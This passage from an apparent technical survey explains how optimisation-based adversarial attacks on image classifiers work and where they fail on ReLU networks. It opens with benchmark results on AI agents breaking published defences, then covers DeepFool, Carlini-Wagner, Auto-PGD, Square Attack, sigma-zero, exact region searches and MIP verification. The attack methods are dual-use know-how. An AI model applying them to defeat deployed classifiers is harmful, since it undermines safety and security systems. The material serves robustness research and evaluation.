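Finding a good substitute gradient has usually been expert work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can do it. The agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that the defended classifier misclassifies. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse. An attack counts as successful if it cuts accuracy to less than half its original level.

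| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two models are almost equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many published defences. Success on tidy code is therefore a poor predictor of success on research code.

An earlier version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where the agents got stuck by splitting the work into four steps. Of the 51 published defences, the best agent at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, got a working forward pass for 31, a differentiable version for 22, a successful FGSM attack for 13 and a successful PGD attack for 11. When the second step failed, the cause was almost always an operation with no straightforward differentiable version.

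Some agents wrote a substitute that did not resemble the operation. One wrapped a non-differentiable operation in a custom gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, which was no longer zero but gave no useful direction for the attack. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agents could take gradient steps but never found the right fix. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, largely because they kept calling functions that version does not have.

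A success on the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken, because the benchmark's implementation may have poor settings. The success rates date from mid-2025, so they are not an estimate of what current models can do.

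## What each optimisation-based attack assumes about the classifier

Once an attacker has a usable gradient, an optimisation algorithm turns it into a perturbation. Most of these algorithms suit particular kinds of function, such as those that curve smoothly or those whose decision boundary is flat near the input. A ReLU network fits some of these descriptions exactly and others only within one linear region. The mismatch is often harmless, but in a few cases it makes an attack fail completely.

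### L-BFGS and missing curvature

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label $t$. The condition that the label must be $t$ is hard for a solver to handle, so, as Carlini and Wagner explain, they minimised a weighted sum instead:

$$\min_{x'}\;c\,\|x'-x\|_2^2+L_t(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad x'\in[0,1]^n .$$

Here $L_t$ is the cross-entropy loss with $t$ as the correct class. The attack repeats the minimisation for different values of $c$ to find the one that gives the closest adversarial example.

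The attack's optimiser, L-BFGS, is a quasi-Newton method. Newton's method chooses each step using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how a function curves. L-BFGS estimates this matrix from the gradients it has already computed. If a step $s$ changed the gradient by $y$, the estimate $B$ must satisfy $Bs=y$.

Inside a linear region the logits of a ReLU network are affine, so all their second derivatives are zero. Any curvature in $L_t$ comes from the softmax and the logarithm, and its Hessian is

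$$J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)J,$$

where the rows of $J$ are the input gradients of the logits and $p$ holds the class probabilities. With $k$ classes this matrix has rank at most $k-1$. For a ten-class network and a photograph with 150,528 input values, the loss therefore curves in at most nine independent directions and is a straight line in all the others. The squared distance adds the same curvature, $2c$, in every direction.

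When a step crosses from one linear region to another, the curvature that L-BFGS estimates depends on the step's length. In the example network, the second entry of the margin's gradient jumps by 6 when $x_2$ crosses $-0.5$. L-BFGS estimates a curvature of 30 if a step of 0.2 along $x_2$ crosses this kink, and 300 if the step is 0.02, although the margin's true curvature is zero on both sides. These inaccurate estimates can still be useful, because high estimated curvature across a kink makes the next steps across it short while steps along it stay long, which suits a minimum on the kink.

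The attack succeeded on every image despite the missing curvature. Its main drawback was speed. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that the optimisation took so much computation that training networks on adversarial examples was impractical at the time.

### DeepFool and the flat boundary

For a linear classifier, the closest point on the decision boundary has a formula, so no search is needed. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply that formula repeatedly to a network. With two classes and margin $m$, the algorithm is:

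1. Compute $m$ and its gradient at the current point.
2. Move by $-\dfrac{m}{\|\nabla m\|_2^2}\nabla m$, which is the shortest step to the place where the linear approximation of $m$ is zero.
3. Repeat until the prediction changes.
4. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often end exactly on the boundary.

With more than two classes, each step moves towards the class with the smallest ratio of logit gap to gradient length. MALT uses the same ratio to choose its target classes.

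DeepFool's formula gives the right answer in one step if the boundary is flat between the current point and the nearest adversarial example. The example network satisfies this condition at the origin, where $m=1.5$ and $\nabla m=(2,1)$. The first step goes to $(-0.6,-0.3)$, at an $L_2$ distance of 0.671. This point is still in the u-only region, so the linear approximation is exact and the margin is zero. The 2% overshoot moves the point to $(-0.612,-0.306)$, where the margin is $-0.03$ and the prediction is wrong.

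The condition fails if the attack starts at $(0,-0.4)$, where the margin is 1.1, because the boundary bends at $(-0.5,-0.5)$.

| Step | Point | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0,-0.4)$ | 1.10 |
| 1 | $(-0.440,-0.620)$ | 0.72 |
| 2 | $(-0.490,-0.496)$ | 0.025 |
| 3 | $(-0.4996,-0.5008)$ | 0.005 |

The first step crosses the kink, so the margin is 0.72 instead of the predicted 0. Later steps correct the error with new gradients, and the points converge to $(-0.5,-0.5)$, the closest point on the boundary, 0.51 away.

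This network's margin is convex because it adds ReLUs with positive weights. Its linear approximation therefore never lies above it, so DeepFool's first step cannot be longer than the true distance. This proves that 0.671 is the minimum distance from the origin. The margin of a network is not convex in general, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as a greedy algorithm that is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

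DeepFool also needs a non-zero gradient. At $(-3,0)$, where both units are off, step 2 divides by zero. The overshoot can also fail by crossing a kink. In the $L_\infty$ version, each step changes every coordinate by $m/\|\nabla m\|_1$, which moves the origin to $(-0.5,-0.5)$. Multiplying by the overshoot factor of 1.02 gives $(-0.51,-0.51)$, on the far side of the kink, where the margin is $+0.03$ and the prediction is correct again.

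DeepFool worked well on ordinary networks. On NIN, a CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's $L_2$ norm and took 1.1 seconds per image, while L-BFGS's was 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds. DeepFool's perturbations were also 5 times smaller than FGSM's on one digit classifier and more than 10 times smaller on two ImageNet networks. The comparison with FGSM favours DeepFool because it uses $L_2$ size, and FGSM spreads its perturbation over every pixel.

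### FAB and the distance from the original

DeepFool steps from its current point towards the decision boundary, with nothing pulling it back towards the original image. The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack adds that pull.

1. Replace the boundary with its linear approximation at the current point.
2. Project both the current point and the original image onto this flat boundary, keeping pixels within their valid range.
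3. Take a weighted average of the two projections and go slightly beyond it.
4. If the new point is misclassified, record it, move 10% of the way back to the original and continue from there.

The original's projection receives less weight as the current point gets closer to the boundary, and never more than a fixed cap. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* explains that the linear approximation is reliable only near the point where the attack computed it, and the original may be far away. In the run from $(0,-0.4)$, the flat boundary after the first step is the line $2x_1-5x_2=1.5$, which is correct only below the kink. The original's projection onto this line is about $(-0.03,-0.31)$, above the kink, where the margin is 1.12. With a cap of 0.1, this projection gets only a tenth of the weight.

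FAB needs the decision boundary to be flat only close to the current point, a weaker requirement than DeepFool's. The FAB paper notes that the linear approximation of a ReLU network is exact locally. FAB also needs the margin to be continuous, because it finishes with a short search along the line between the original input and the best adversarial example, where the margin must pass through zero. This holds for ReLU networks but not for a classifier that rounds its input.

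FAB also fails when the gradient is zero, and its random restarts may not help. Each restart begins at half the radius of the best perturbation found so far, or at half the budget if it has found none. Around $(-3,0)$ with an $L_\infty$ budget of 1, FAB therefore restarts 0.5 away, where both units are always off. PGD draws its starting points from the whole budget, and a quarter of them succeed.

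### Carlini–Wagner: seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner also minimise a weighted sum, but they treat the choice of the second term as something to test. They want a function $f$ that is zero or negative exactly when the network predicts the target $t$, and then solve

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_p+c\,f(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n .$$

They compared seven candidates on 1,000 attacks. The table gives the results on digits with a randomly chosen target. The average sizes include only successful attacks.

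| Function | What it uses | Success | Average $L_2$ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | Cross-entropy loss for the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| $f_2$ | Highest other probability minus the target's, cut off at zero | 44% | 3.22 |
| $f_3$ | The same difference of probabilities, passed through softplus | 44% | 3.47 |
| $f_4$ | 0.5 minus the target's probability, cut off at zero | 55% | 4.03 |
| $f_5$ | Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
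| $f_6$ | Highest other logit minus the target's, cut off at zero | 100% | 3.47 |
| $f_7$ | The same difference of logits, passed through softplus | 100% | 3.53 |

(The formulas printed in the paper for $f_1$ and $f_5$ contain errors. The one for $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.)

The average perturbations for $f_2$ to $f_4$ are misleadingly small because those attacks failed on the harder images. Among the functions whose attacks always succeeded, cross-entropy gave the largest perturbations, although earlier papers had recommended it most often.

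Carlini and Wagner explain the differences through the constant $c$. The attack moves away from the original image only if $c$ times the fall in $f$ exceeds the added distance, so $c$ must be larger than $1/\|\nabla f\|$. For $f_1$, the gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, a 500,000-fold increase. A constant large enough to start the attack is far too large by the end, when the distance has almost no effect on the optimisation. The average constant for $f_4$ was $10^6$.

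A difference of logits avoids this if the logits change at a steady rate between the image and the adversarial example, as Carlini and Wagner found on their ReLU networks. They chose $f_6$, which uses this difference, so the attack needs the logits, not just the probabilities.

### Carlini–Wagner: pixel limits and the search for the constant

The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that have momentum, because the optimiser does not know that its last step was cut short. Putting the clipping inside the objective creates flat spots, since a pixel that has gone far beyond its limit has a zero derivative. Carlini and Wagner instead optimise a new variable $w$, with

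$$x'=\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1),$$

which gives a valid image for any $w$. The complete $L_2$ attack is

$$\min_w\;\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

A positive $\kappa$ makes the attack look for a more confident mistake, and they set it to 0 in their experiments.

The change of variables shrinks the gradients of almost black or almost white pixels, because the derivative of $x'$ with respect to $w$ is $2x'(1-x')$, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only 0.02 for a pixel of value 0.01. Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner used, reduces this effect by rescaling each coordinate's step. Their results give little reason to prefer the new variable over clipping after each step. With $f_6$, the average perturbation size was 3.41 for clipping and 3.47 for the change of variables.

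Carlini and Wagner choose $c$, the weight on the misclassification term, by binary search for the smallest value at which the attack succeeds. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best one over all values of $c$ for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%. The search used 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 forward and backward passes per target. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps, so most of the steps added little.

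### A minimum on the attack's own kink

For the example network, the other class is the target, so the difference of logits is $m$ itself. Starting from the origin, the attack minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2+c\max(m(\delta),0)$. While the margin is positive, the gradient of this sum is $2\delta+c\,(2,1)$, which is zero at

$$\delta=(-c,-c/2),\qquad m=1.5-2.5c .$$

As $c$ rises to 0.6, the solution moves in a straight line to $(-0.6,-0.3)$, where the margin reaches zero. It stays there for every larger $c$, because going further would add distance without reducing the second term, and going back would make the second term positive. DeepFool reached the same point in one step.

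This solution lies on a kink that comes from cutting off the difference of logits at zero, not from the network, so the kink would exist even if the classifier were smooth. Plain gradient descent does not settle there. With $c=1$ and a step size of 0.1, a point just short of the boundary moves by $(-0.08,-0.04)$, and a point just past it moves back by $(0.12,0.06)$. With $c=10$, a point just short of the boundary moves by about $(-1.88,-0.94)$ and overshoots badly. This fits Carlini and Wagner's observation that large constants always succeed but give larger perturbations, and is one reason to search for the smallest constant that succeeds.

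Rounding can also undo an adversarial example that ends so close to the boundary, because image files store whole-number pixel values. Carlini and Wagner repaired such examples by changing one pixel at a time, which worked in every case.

Like PGD, the attack stays at $(-3,0)$ for any value of $c$, since the logits have zero gradient there. Carlini and Wagner suggest using random starting points to reduce the risk of getting stuck in a poor local minimum. They draw these points from the region no farther from the original input than the closest adversarial example found so far.

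### Oscillation on max-type layers

The Carlini–Wagner attack also needs its gradient to stay informative from one step to the next. Grindstaff, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks*, study a network whose last layer violates this requirement. A "tropical" layer takes its name from tropical geometry, in which the maximum replaces addition. If $h$ is the output of the previous layer, output $j$ of the tropical layer is

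$$z_j=\max_i(h_i+w_{ji})-\min_i(h_i+w_{ji}),$$

and the network predicts the class with the smallest output. Earlier work had reported that such networks resist the Carlini–Wagner attack without any special training.

The gradient of $z_j$ with respect to $h$ has only two nonzero entries, $+1$ for the largest term and $-1$ for the smallest. The difference between two outputs therefore depends on at most four entries of $h$ at a time. A step that lowers the largest term may raise the second-largest, which then becomes the largest. The next step lowers that term and may raise the first again.

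Grindstaff and colleagues illustrate this with the larger of $x_1^2+2x_2$ and $x_1^2-2x_2$, which equals $x_1^2+2|x_2|$ and has its minimum at $(0,0)$. With a step size of 0.1 and $x_2$ starting at 0.05, gradient descent shrinks $x_1$ towards zero, but $x_2$ alternates forever between 0.05 and $-0.15$. According to Grindstaff and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner ran into a similar problem when they replaced the $L_2$ distance with the largest change to any pixel.

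Grindstaff and colleagues replace each maximum in the attack's objective with the sum of the amounts by which entries exceed a threshold, and treat each minimum similarly. This makes the attack push down all the large entries together. They tested the modified attack on two digit classifiers with more than 99% accuracy, one with mostly tanh units and one with ReLUs.

| Last layer and attack | ReLU network | Tanh network |
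|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layer, original attack | 97% | 97% |
| Tropical layer, original attack | 42% | 61% |
| Tropical layer, modified attack | 63% | 72% |
| Tropical layer, original attack, 10 random starts | 59% | 73% |
| Tropical layer, modified attack, 10 random starts | 87% | 98% |

Most of the apparent robustness disappears once the attack accounts for the layer. The remaining 13% on the ReLU network may be real, or a better attack may remove it.

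Like tropical layers, ReLU layers have kinks, but a hidden ReLU layer usually passes back gradients from many units at once. When one unit switches, the contributions from the other units stay the same, whereas one switch in a tropical layer can replace half of the gradient entries available to the attack.

### Auto-PGD and progress in the loss

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the user does not have to choose a step size. The attack uses momentum and shortens its steps when the loss stops improving. It assumes only that following the gradient raises the loss often enough, and that a lack of progress means the steps are too long. It does not estimate curvature or the position of the decision boundary.

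On a ReLU network, this idea can fail for a single step but hold over several. In the earlier PGD run with steps of 0.5 and $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)=0$, the second step goes from the kink at $(-0.5,-0.5)$ to $(-1,-1)$ and raises the margin from 0 to 1.5. A rule that went back and halved the step size after every failed step would try $(-0.75,-0.75)$, with a margin of 0.75, then $(-0.625,-0.625)$, with a margin of 0.375. No step length helps, because the computed gradient at the kink points the wrong way in $x_2$. Auto-PGD avoids getting stuck there because it judges progress over blocks of steps, and the next full-length step succeeds.

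Auto-PGD also relies on having enough steps. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran it for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 on 85 images from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. For most images, it reached its highest loss after step 100, where AutoAttack stops by default, and for some even the longer limit may have been too short. A higher loss does not always change the prediction, so these results do not show how many adversarial examples the default misses.

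Like all forms of PGD, Auto-PGD needs a projection back into the budget. Simple formulas exist for the $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances but not for most others, such as the perceptual distance, which compares two images by the internal activations of a second network. On ImageNet-100, PGD with a margin loss and an approximate projection for this distance fooled a classifier on 38.5% of images, while a solver that needs no projection fooled it on 100%.

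### Square Attack without gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not use gradients. According to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), the attack repeatedly picks a random square of pixels, changes them by the full perturbation budget, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds. The loss is the margin, according to *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), so the attack needs the classifier's scores but not its weights.

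Kinks, saturated softmax probabilities and zero gradients do not directly affect this method. At $(-3,0)$ with an $L_\infty$ budget of 1, the two corners of the square of allowed inputs with $x_2=-1$ are adversarial, so a random corner succeeds half the time. Gradient attacks that start from the original input never move there.

At the origin the result is the opposite. The $L_\infty$ version changes every input by the full budget, up or down, so like FGSM it only produces corners and cannot reach the adversarial examples along the edge $x_1=-1$. This restriction matters less for images, which have thousands of inputs and an enormous number of corners.

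Square Attack still needs the classifier's scores to change when it changes the image. Its square perturbations suit convolutional filters, which also process small patches. It was 1.8 to 3 times more query-efficient than the best earlier black-box attack on ImageNet, and Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it sometimes beat white-box attacks. It is usually weaker than white-box attacks against adversarially trained models. In Liang and colleagues' tests, it left a CIFAR-10 model with 71.6% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03, while Auto-PGD with the margin loss left 67.7%.

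### How AutoAttack combines them

AutoAttack runs four of these attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Croce and Hein's original version used Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD on the scale-free difference-of-logits-ratio loss, FAB and Square Attack, and ran the three white-box attacks for 100 steps each. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the version now in use, in which the second Auto-PGD run and FAB are targeted.

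The four attacks fail under different conditions. The cross-entropy loss can saturate, unlike a loss based on a ratio of logit differences. Auto-PGD needs a limit on perturbation size in advance, while FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can work even when they are all zero. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well. They also found that attacks with similar overall scores often succeeded on different images, so the combination was stronger than any one of them.

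### Non-smooth constraints

A ReLU network's output has kinks, and the limit on the perturbation can be non-smooth too. The $L_0$ distance, which counts changed inputs, is harder to optimise by gradient descent than a function with kinks, because it jumps when an input first changes and its derivative is zero everywhere else. As with rounding, no step size or choice of $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)$ helps, and the problem would remain if the classifier were smooth.

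Carlini and Wagner's $L_0$ attack avoids optimising the number of changed pixels directly by running their $L_2$ attack repeatedly. After each run, it fixes the pixels that matter least at their original values, and it stops when the $L_2$ attack can no longer succeed. On the example network, the first run gives $(-0.6,-0.3)$. Fixing $x_2$ and running again moves only $x_1$, to $-0.75$, the smallest change to one input that reaches the boundary.

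Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta)=\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},\qquad\sigma=10^{-3}.$$

The attack uses a smooth count of the changed inputs, in which a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. It minimises this count, divided by the number of inputs, plus a logit difference cut off at zero. The logit difference dominates until the prediction changes, and then only the smooth count has a gradient.

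The smooth count tends to leave many tiny changes that are not exactly zero, so after each step the attack sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold if the input is adversarial and lowers it if not. The threshold starts at 0.3, and the step size starts at 1 and shrinks slowly.

On the example network, ignoring that small shrinkage, three steps are enough.

| Step | Perturbation | Margin | Inputs changed |
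|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(-1,-0.5)$ | $-1.00$ | 2 |
| 2 | $(-0.87,0.5)$ | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | $(-1.87,0)$ | $-2.25$ | 1 |

In the second step, only the smooth count has a gradient, and it acts mainly on $x_2$, the smaller change. The step overshoots, and the prediction becomes correct again. The third step follows the logit difference and brings $x_2$ close to zero, and the threshold then sets it to zero.

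The attack uses the classifier's own gradient, so it makes the same assumptions about the network as the Carlini–Wagner attack. But it avoids the search over $c$, because the logit difference disappears from the objective once the attack succeeds. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it changed a median of 11 of the 3,072 input values, compared with 16 for the next best attack.

### A proof that needs smoothness

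A pixel-sparse attack may change only a few pixels, but may change each of them completely. A full change is a long step for a gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the error. If $g$ is the gradient of the margin at one pixel with $C$ colour channels, and the attack changes that pixel by $v$, then

$$|\Delta m-g\cdot v|\le\frac{\lambda C}{2}.$$

Here $\Delta m$ is the true change in the margin and $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient can change with the pixel. The proof requires such a $\lambda$ to exist. According to the paper, ReLU networks satisfy this condition only piecewise.

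In the example network, according to the gradient, moving $x_2$ from 0 to $-1$ should lower the margin by 1, but it raises the margin by 2. The gradient jumps by 6 at the kink, so no finite $\lambda$ holds over the whole step. Within each linear region, $\lambda$ is zero and the gradient's prediction is exact. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for a step that crosses a kink, and the paper uses it to explain its measurements, not to predict them.

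Those measurements show that the problem is large in practice. On nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and true effect of changing a pixel was between 0.10 and 0.28. On five ImageNet models, it was between $-0.21$ and 0.04. These errors include the effects of any change in the gradient as the pixel changes, not only those caused by ReLU kinks. The sign of the gradient was more reliable. On the CIFAR-10 models, it picked the best of the eight extreme colours for a pixel 26% to 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

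The paper's attack, GRS, uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to swap in and out, then runs the network and keeps a swap only if the true loss improves. This check does not require the classifier to be smooth. When the researchers removed it and accepted every swap, the attack failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more images.

At a fixed budget of 20 pixels, σ-zero failed on 19% to 37% of images across the nine CIFAR-10 models, and GRS failed on 3% to 12%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to σ-zero, which does not aim for a particular budget and minimises the number of changed values, not pixels. Each colour pixel has three values.

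### A solver built for kinks

If the lack of smoothness were the main obstacle, a solver that does not need smoothness should find many more adversarial examples. Liang and colleagues tested this using PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained problems. Standard solvers require functions with continuous derivatives, which rules out both ReLU networks and the $L_\infty$ distance, but PyGRANSO needs derivatives only almost everywhere. Like L-BFGS, it estimates curvature from successive gradients, and it chooses each step length by evaluating the function. It also reports how close the result is to a point where no small move would help, so a user can tell whether it stopped too early.

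The distance limit was harder to handle than the classifier. The subgradient of the $L_\infty$ distance is non-zero only at the pixels that have changed most, so each step may adjust only a few pixels. Liang and colleagues replaced this limit with a separate limit on each pixel, then combined these into a single constraint on the $L_2$ norm of the violations. This constraint also has a kink, but the solver runs much faster with one constraint than with thousands.

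The table compares robust accuracy, which is lower under stronger attacks. The middle columns use the margin loss, and the last two combine runs with the margin and cross-entropy losses.

| Dataset and budget | Auto-PGD | PyGRANSO | Auto-PGD, both losses | Both attacks, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 81.06% | 81.02% | 80.92% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.03 | 67.71% | 68.20% | 67.33% | 67.26% |
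| ImageNet-100, $L_2$ 4.7 | 44.06% | 43.52% | 40.86% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, $L_\infty$ 0.016 | 47.54% | 47.72% | 45.20% | 45.12% |

Adding the non-smooth solver lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, although it took about ten times as long as Auto-PGD. With cross-entropy and an $L_\infty$ budget, PyGRANSO did much worse, leaving 88.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy gradient growing during the attack until it outweighs the constraint. So on these models, Auto-PGD lost very little by ignoring the kinks, and the choice of loss mattered more.

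On some minimum-norm problems, the solver found smaller perturbations on average than FAB. Its average $L_1$ perturbation (the sum of the absolute changes) on CIFAR-10 was 12.0, compared with 13.9 for FAB. The $L_2$ averages were 1.00 and 1.02, and the two methods had equal $L_\infty$ averages.

### Assumptions of each attack

| Attack | Information it uses | What it needs | Does a ReLU network provide it? |
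|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Loss and gradients from several steps | Gradient changes that reflect curvature | Only from the loss and the distance; across a kink the estimate depends on step length |
| DeepFool | Logits and their gradients | A flat boundary and a non-zero gradient | Yes within one region; new gradients often correct errors at kinks |
| FAB | Logits and their gradients | A boundary that is flat near the current point, and a continuous margin | Usually, unless the gradient is zero |
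| Carlini–Wagner | Logits and their gradients | A logit difference that changes steadily | Usually, but not in flat regions; tropical layers cause oscillation |
| Auto-PGD | Loss and the sign of its gradient | Progress that shows when steps are too long, and a projection | Usually, if it judges progress over several steps |
| Square Attack | Scores only | Scores that respond to full-budget changes | Usually, but it can miss examples away from the corners |
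| σ-zero | Logits and their gradients | A smooth stand-in for the count of changed inputs, and a useful gradient | The count does not depend on the network; the gradient can fail as in Carlini–Wagner |
| GRS | Loss and its gradient | Suggestions that sometimes improve the true loss | Usually, though its error bound holds only within a region |
| PyGRANSO | Loss, constraints and their gradients | Derivatives almost everywhere | Yes |

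## Attacks that search linear regions, and distance from the exact optimum

A ReLU network is affine within each linear region, so an attack can compute the nearest adversarial example in a given region exactly, without choosing a step size. An attack that did this in every region and kept the closest result would find the minimum-norm perturbation, but realistic networks have far too many regions to search them all.

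### The affine map and the polytope of a region

An activation pattern determines both the network's formula in a region and the boundaries of that region. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, write out both for fully connected networks. Let $W_1$ and $b_1$ be the weights and biases of the hidden layer, and $W_2$ and $b_2$ those of the output layer. Let $\Sigma$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ does the same as applying ReLU throughout the region, so the output is $Vx+a$ with

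$$V=W_2\Sigma W_1,\qquad a=W_2\Sigma b_1+b_2 .$$

For the margin of the example network,

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&-2\end{pmatrix},\quad b_1=\begin{pmatrix}4\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=(1,\;3),\quad b_2=-2.5 .$$

In the region containing the origin, only $u$ is on, so $\Sigma$ has diagonal $(1,0)$. This gives $V=(2,1)$ and $a=4-2.5=1.5$, as in the first table. $V$ is also the gradient the backward pass returns. Deeper networks need the same substitution at each layer.

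The formula holds until some unit's input changes sign. Each unit therefore contributes one linear inequality, and the region is

$$Q=\{z:\;s_i(V_iz+a_i)\ge0\text{ for every hidden unit }i\},$$

where $V_iz+a_i$ is the input to unit $i$ and $s_i$ is $+1$ if the unit is on and $-1$ if it is off. Such a set, with flat faces, is a polytope. For the u-only region the inequalities are $2x_1+x_2+4\ge0$ and $2x_2+1\ge0$. Each polytope includes its own faces, so a point on a kink belongs to every region that meets there, and the software's value for $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)$ no longer matters.

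### One region as a convex program

To find the nearest point in $Q$ where a wrong class $c$ ties with or beats the correct class $y$, the attack solves

$$\min_\delta\|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad (V_c-V_y)(x+\delta)+a_c-a_y\ge0,\quad x+\delta\in Q\cap[0,1]^n .$$

It solves one such problem for each wrong class and keeps the smallest perturbation. All the constraints are linear. For $L_2$ the attack can minimise the squared length, which gives a quadratic program. For $L_\infty$ it adds a variable $t$, requires $-t\le\delta_i\le t$ for every input and minimises $t$, which gives a linear program. For $L_1$ it does the same with a separate $t_i$ for each input and minimises their sum. Both kinds of program are convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

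From the origin, the example network needs four programs for each distance. It has no pixel limits.

| Region | Nearest adversarial point in $L_2$ | $L_2$ distance | $L_\infty$ distance | $L_1$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u-only | $(-0.6,-0.3)$ | 0.671 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| both-on | $(-0.5,-0.5)$ | 0.707 | 0.5 | 1 |
| v-only | $(-1.6,-0.8)$ | 1.789 | 1.542 | 2.25 |
| both-off | $(-1.75,-0.5)$ | 1.820 | 1.75 | 2 |

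The exact $L_2$ minimum is therefore 0.671, which DeepFool also found. The earlier proof that DeepFool's answer was optimal relied on the margin being convex, but checking every region works for any ReLU network. The points in the last two rows lie on the edges of their regions, not on the decision boundary. Their margins are $-0.7$ and $-2.5$, so the network already misclassifies them.

The inequalities also prevent the overshoot that slowed DeepFool when it started from $(0,-0.4)$. The program for the u-only region includes the condition $x_2\ge-0.5$, so it immediately returns the nearest point, $(-0.5,-0.5)$.

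### Why nobody checks every region

According to *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the computation a region-by-region method needs is at most proportional to the number of regions times the computation needed to solve one convex program, and the number of regions can be extremely large.

No clever algorithm is likely to avoid this in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given budget is NP-complete. The underlying reason is that ReLU networks can compute logic. For inputs of 0 or 1,

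$$\text{not }a=1-a,\qquad a\text{ and }b=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad a\text{ or }b=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b).$$

A network can therefore output one class when a logical formula is true and another when it is false. An attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed would also determine whether any combination of inputs makes the formula true, a problem with no known polynomial-time solution. (A full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

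Marro and Lombardi also show that choosing weights that make a network robust, even at a single input, belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe to be harder still. They suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. But the proofs concern networks built to be difficult, and trained networks may be easier.

Early exact solvers were slow. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that one could take a few hours to verify a single example for a network with five input units and 300 hidden units.

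### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent all the activation patterns at once and rule out many of them together. Suppose a ReLU has input $z$ and output $r$, and $z$ always lies between $l$ and $h$, with $l<0<h$. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* represents the unit with a variable $q$ that must be 0 or 1:

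$$r\ge z,\qquad r\ge0,\qquad r\le z-l(1-q),\qquad r\le hq .$$

The first and third inequalities force $r=z$ when $q=1$, and the second and fourth force $r=0$ when $q=0$. A unit whose input cannot change sign within the budget is stable and does not need $q$. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes this "big-M" encoding as the most widely used for ReLU and notes that the choice of $l$ and $h$ is crucial to its speed.

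The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets every $q$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program whose answer is over-optimistic. It then solves the problem with one $q$ fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and discards any branch that cannot improve on the best point found so far.

This method handles the flat region at $(-3,0)$, where PGD got stuck and the attacker must raise $m$ above zero. Within an $L_\infty$ budget of 1, the input to $u$ ranges from $-5$ to 1 and the input to $v$ from $-3$ to 1, so both units are unstable.

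1. With both variables relaxed, the highest possible $m$ is 1.17, so an adversarial example may exist.
2. With $u$ fixed on, the highest possible $m$ is $-1$, so this branch contains no adversarial example.
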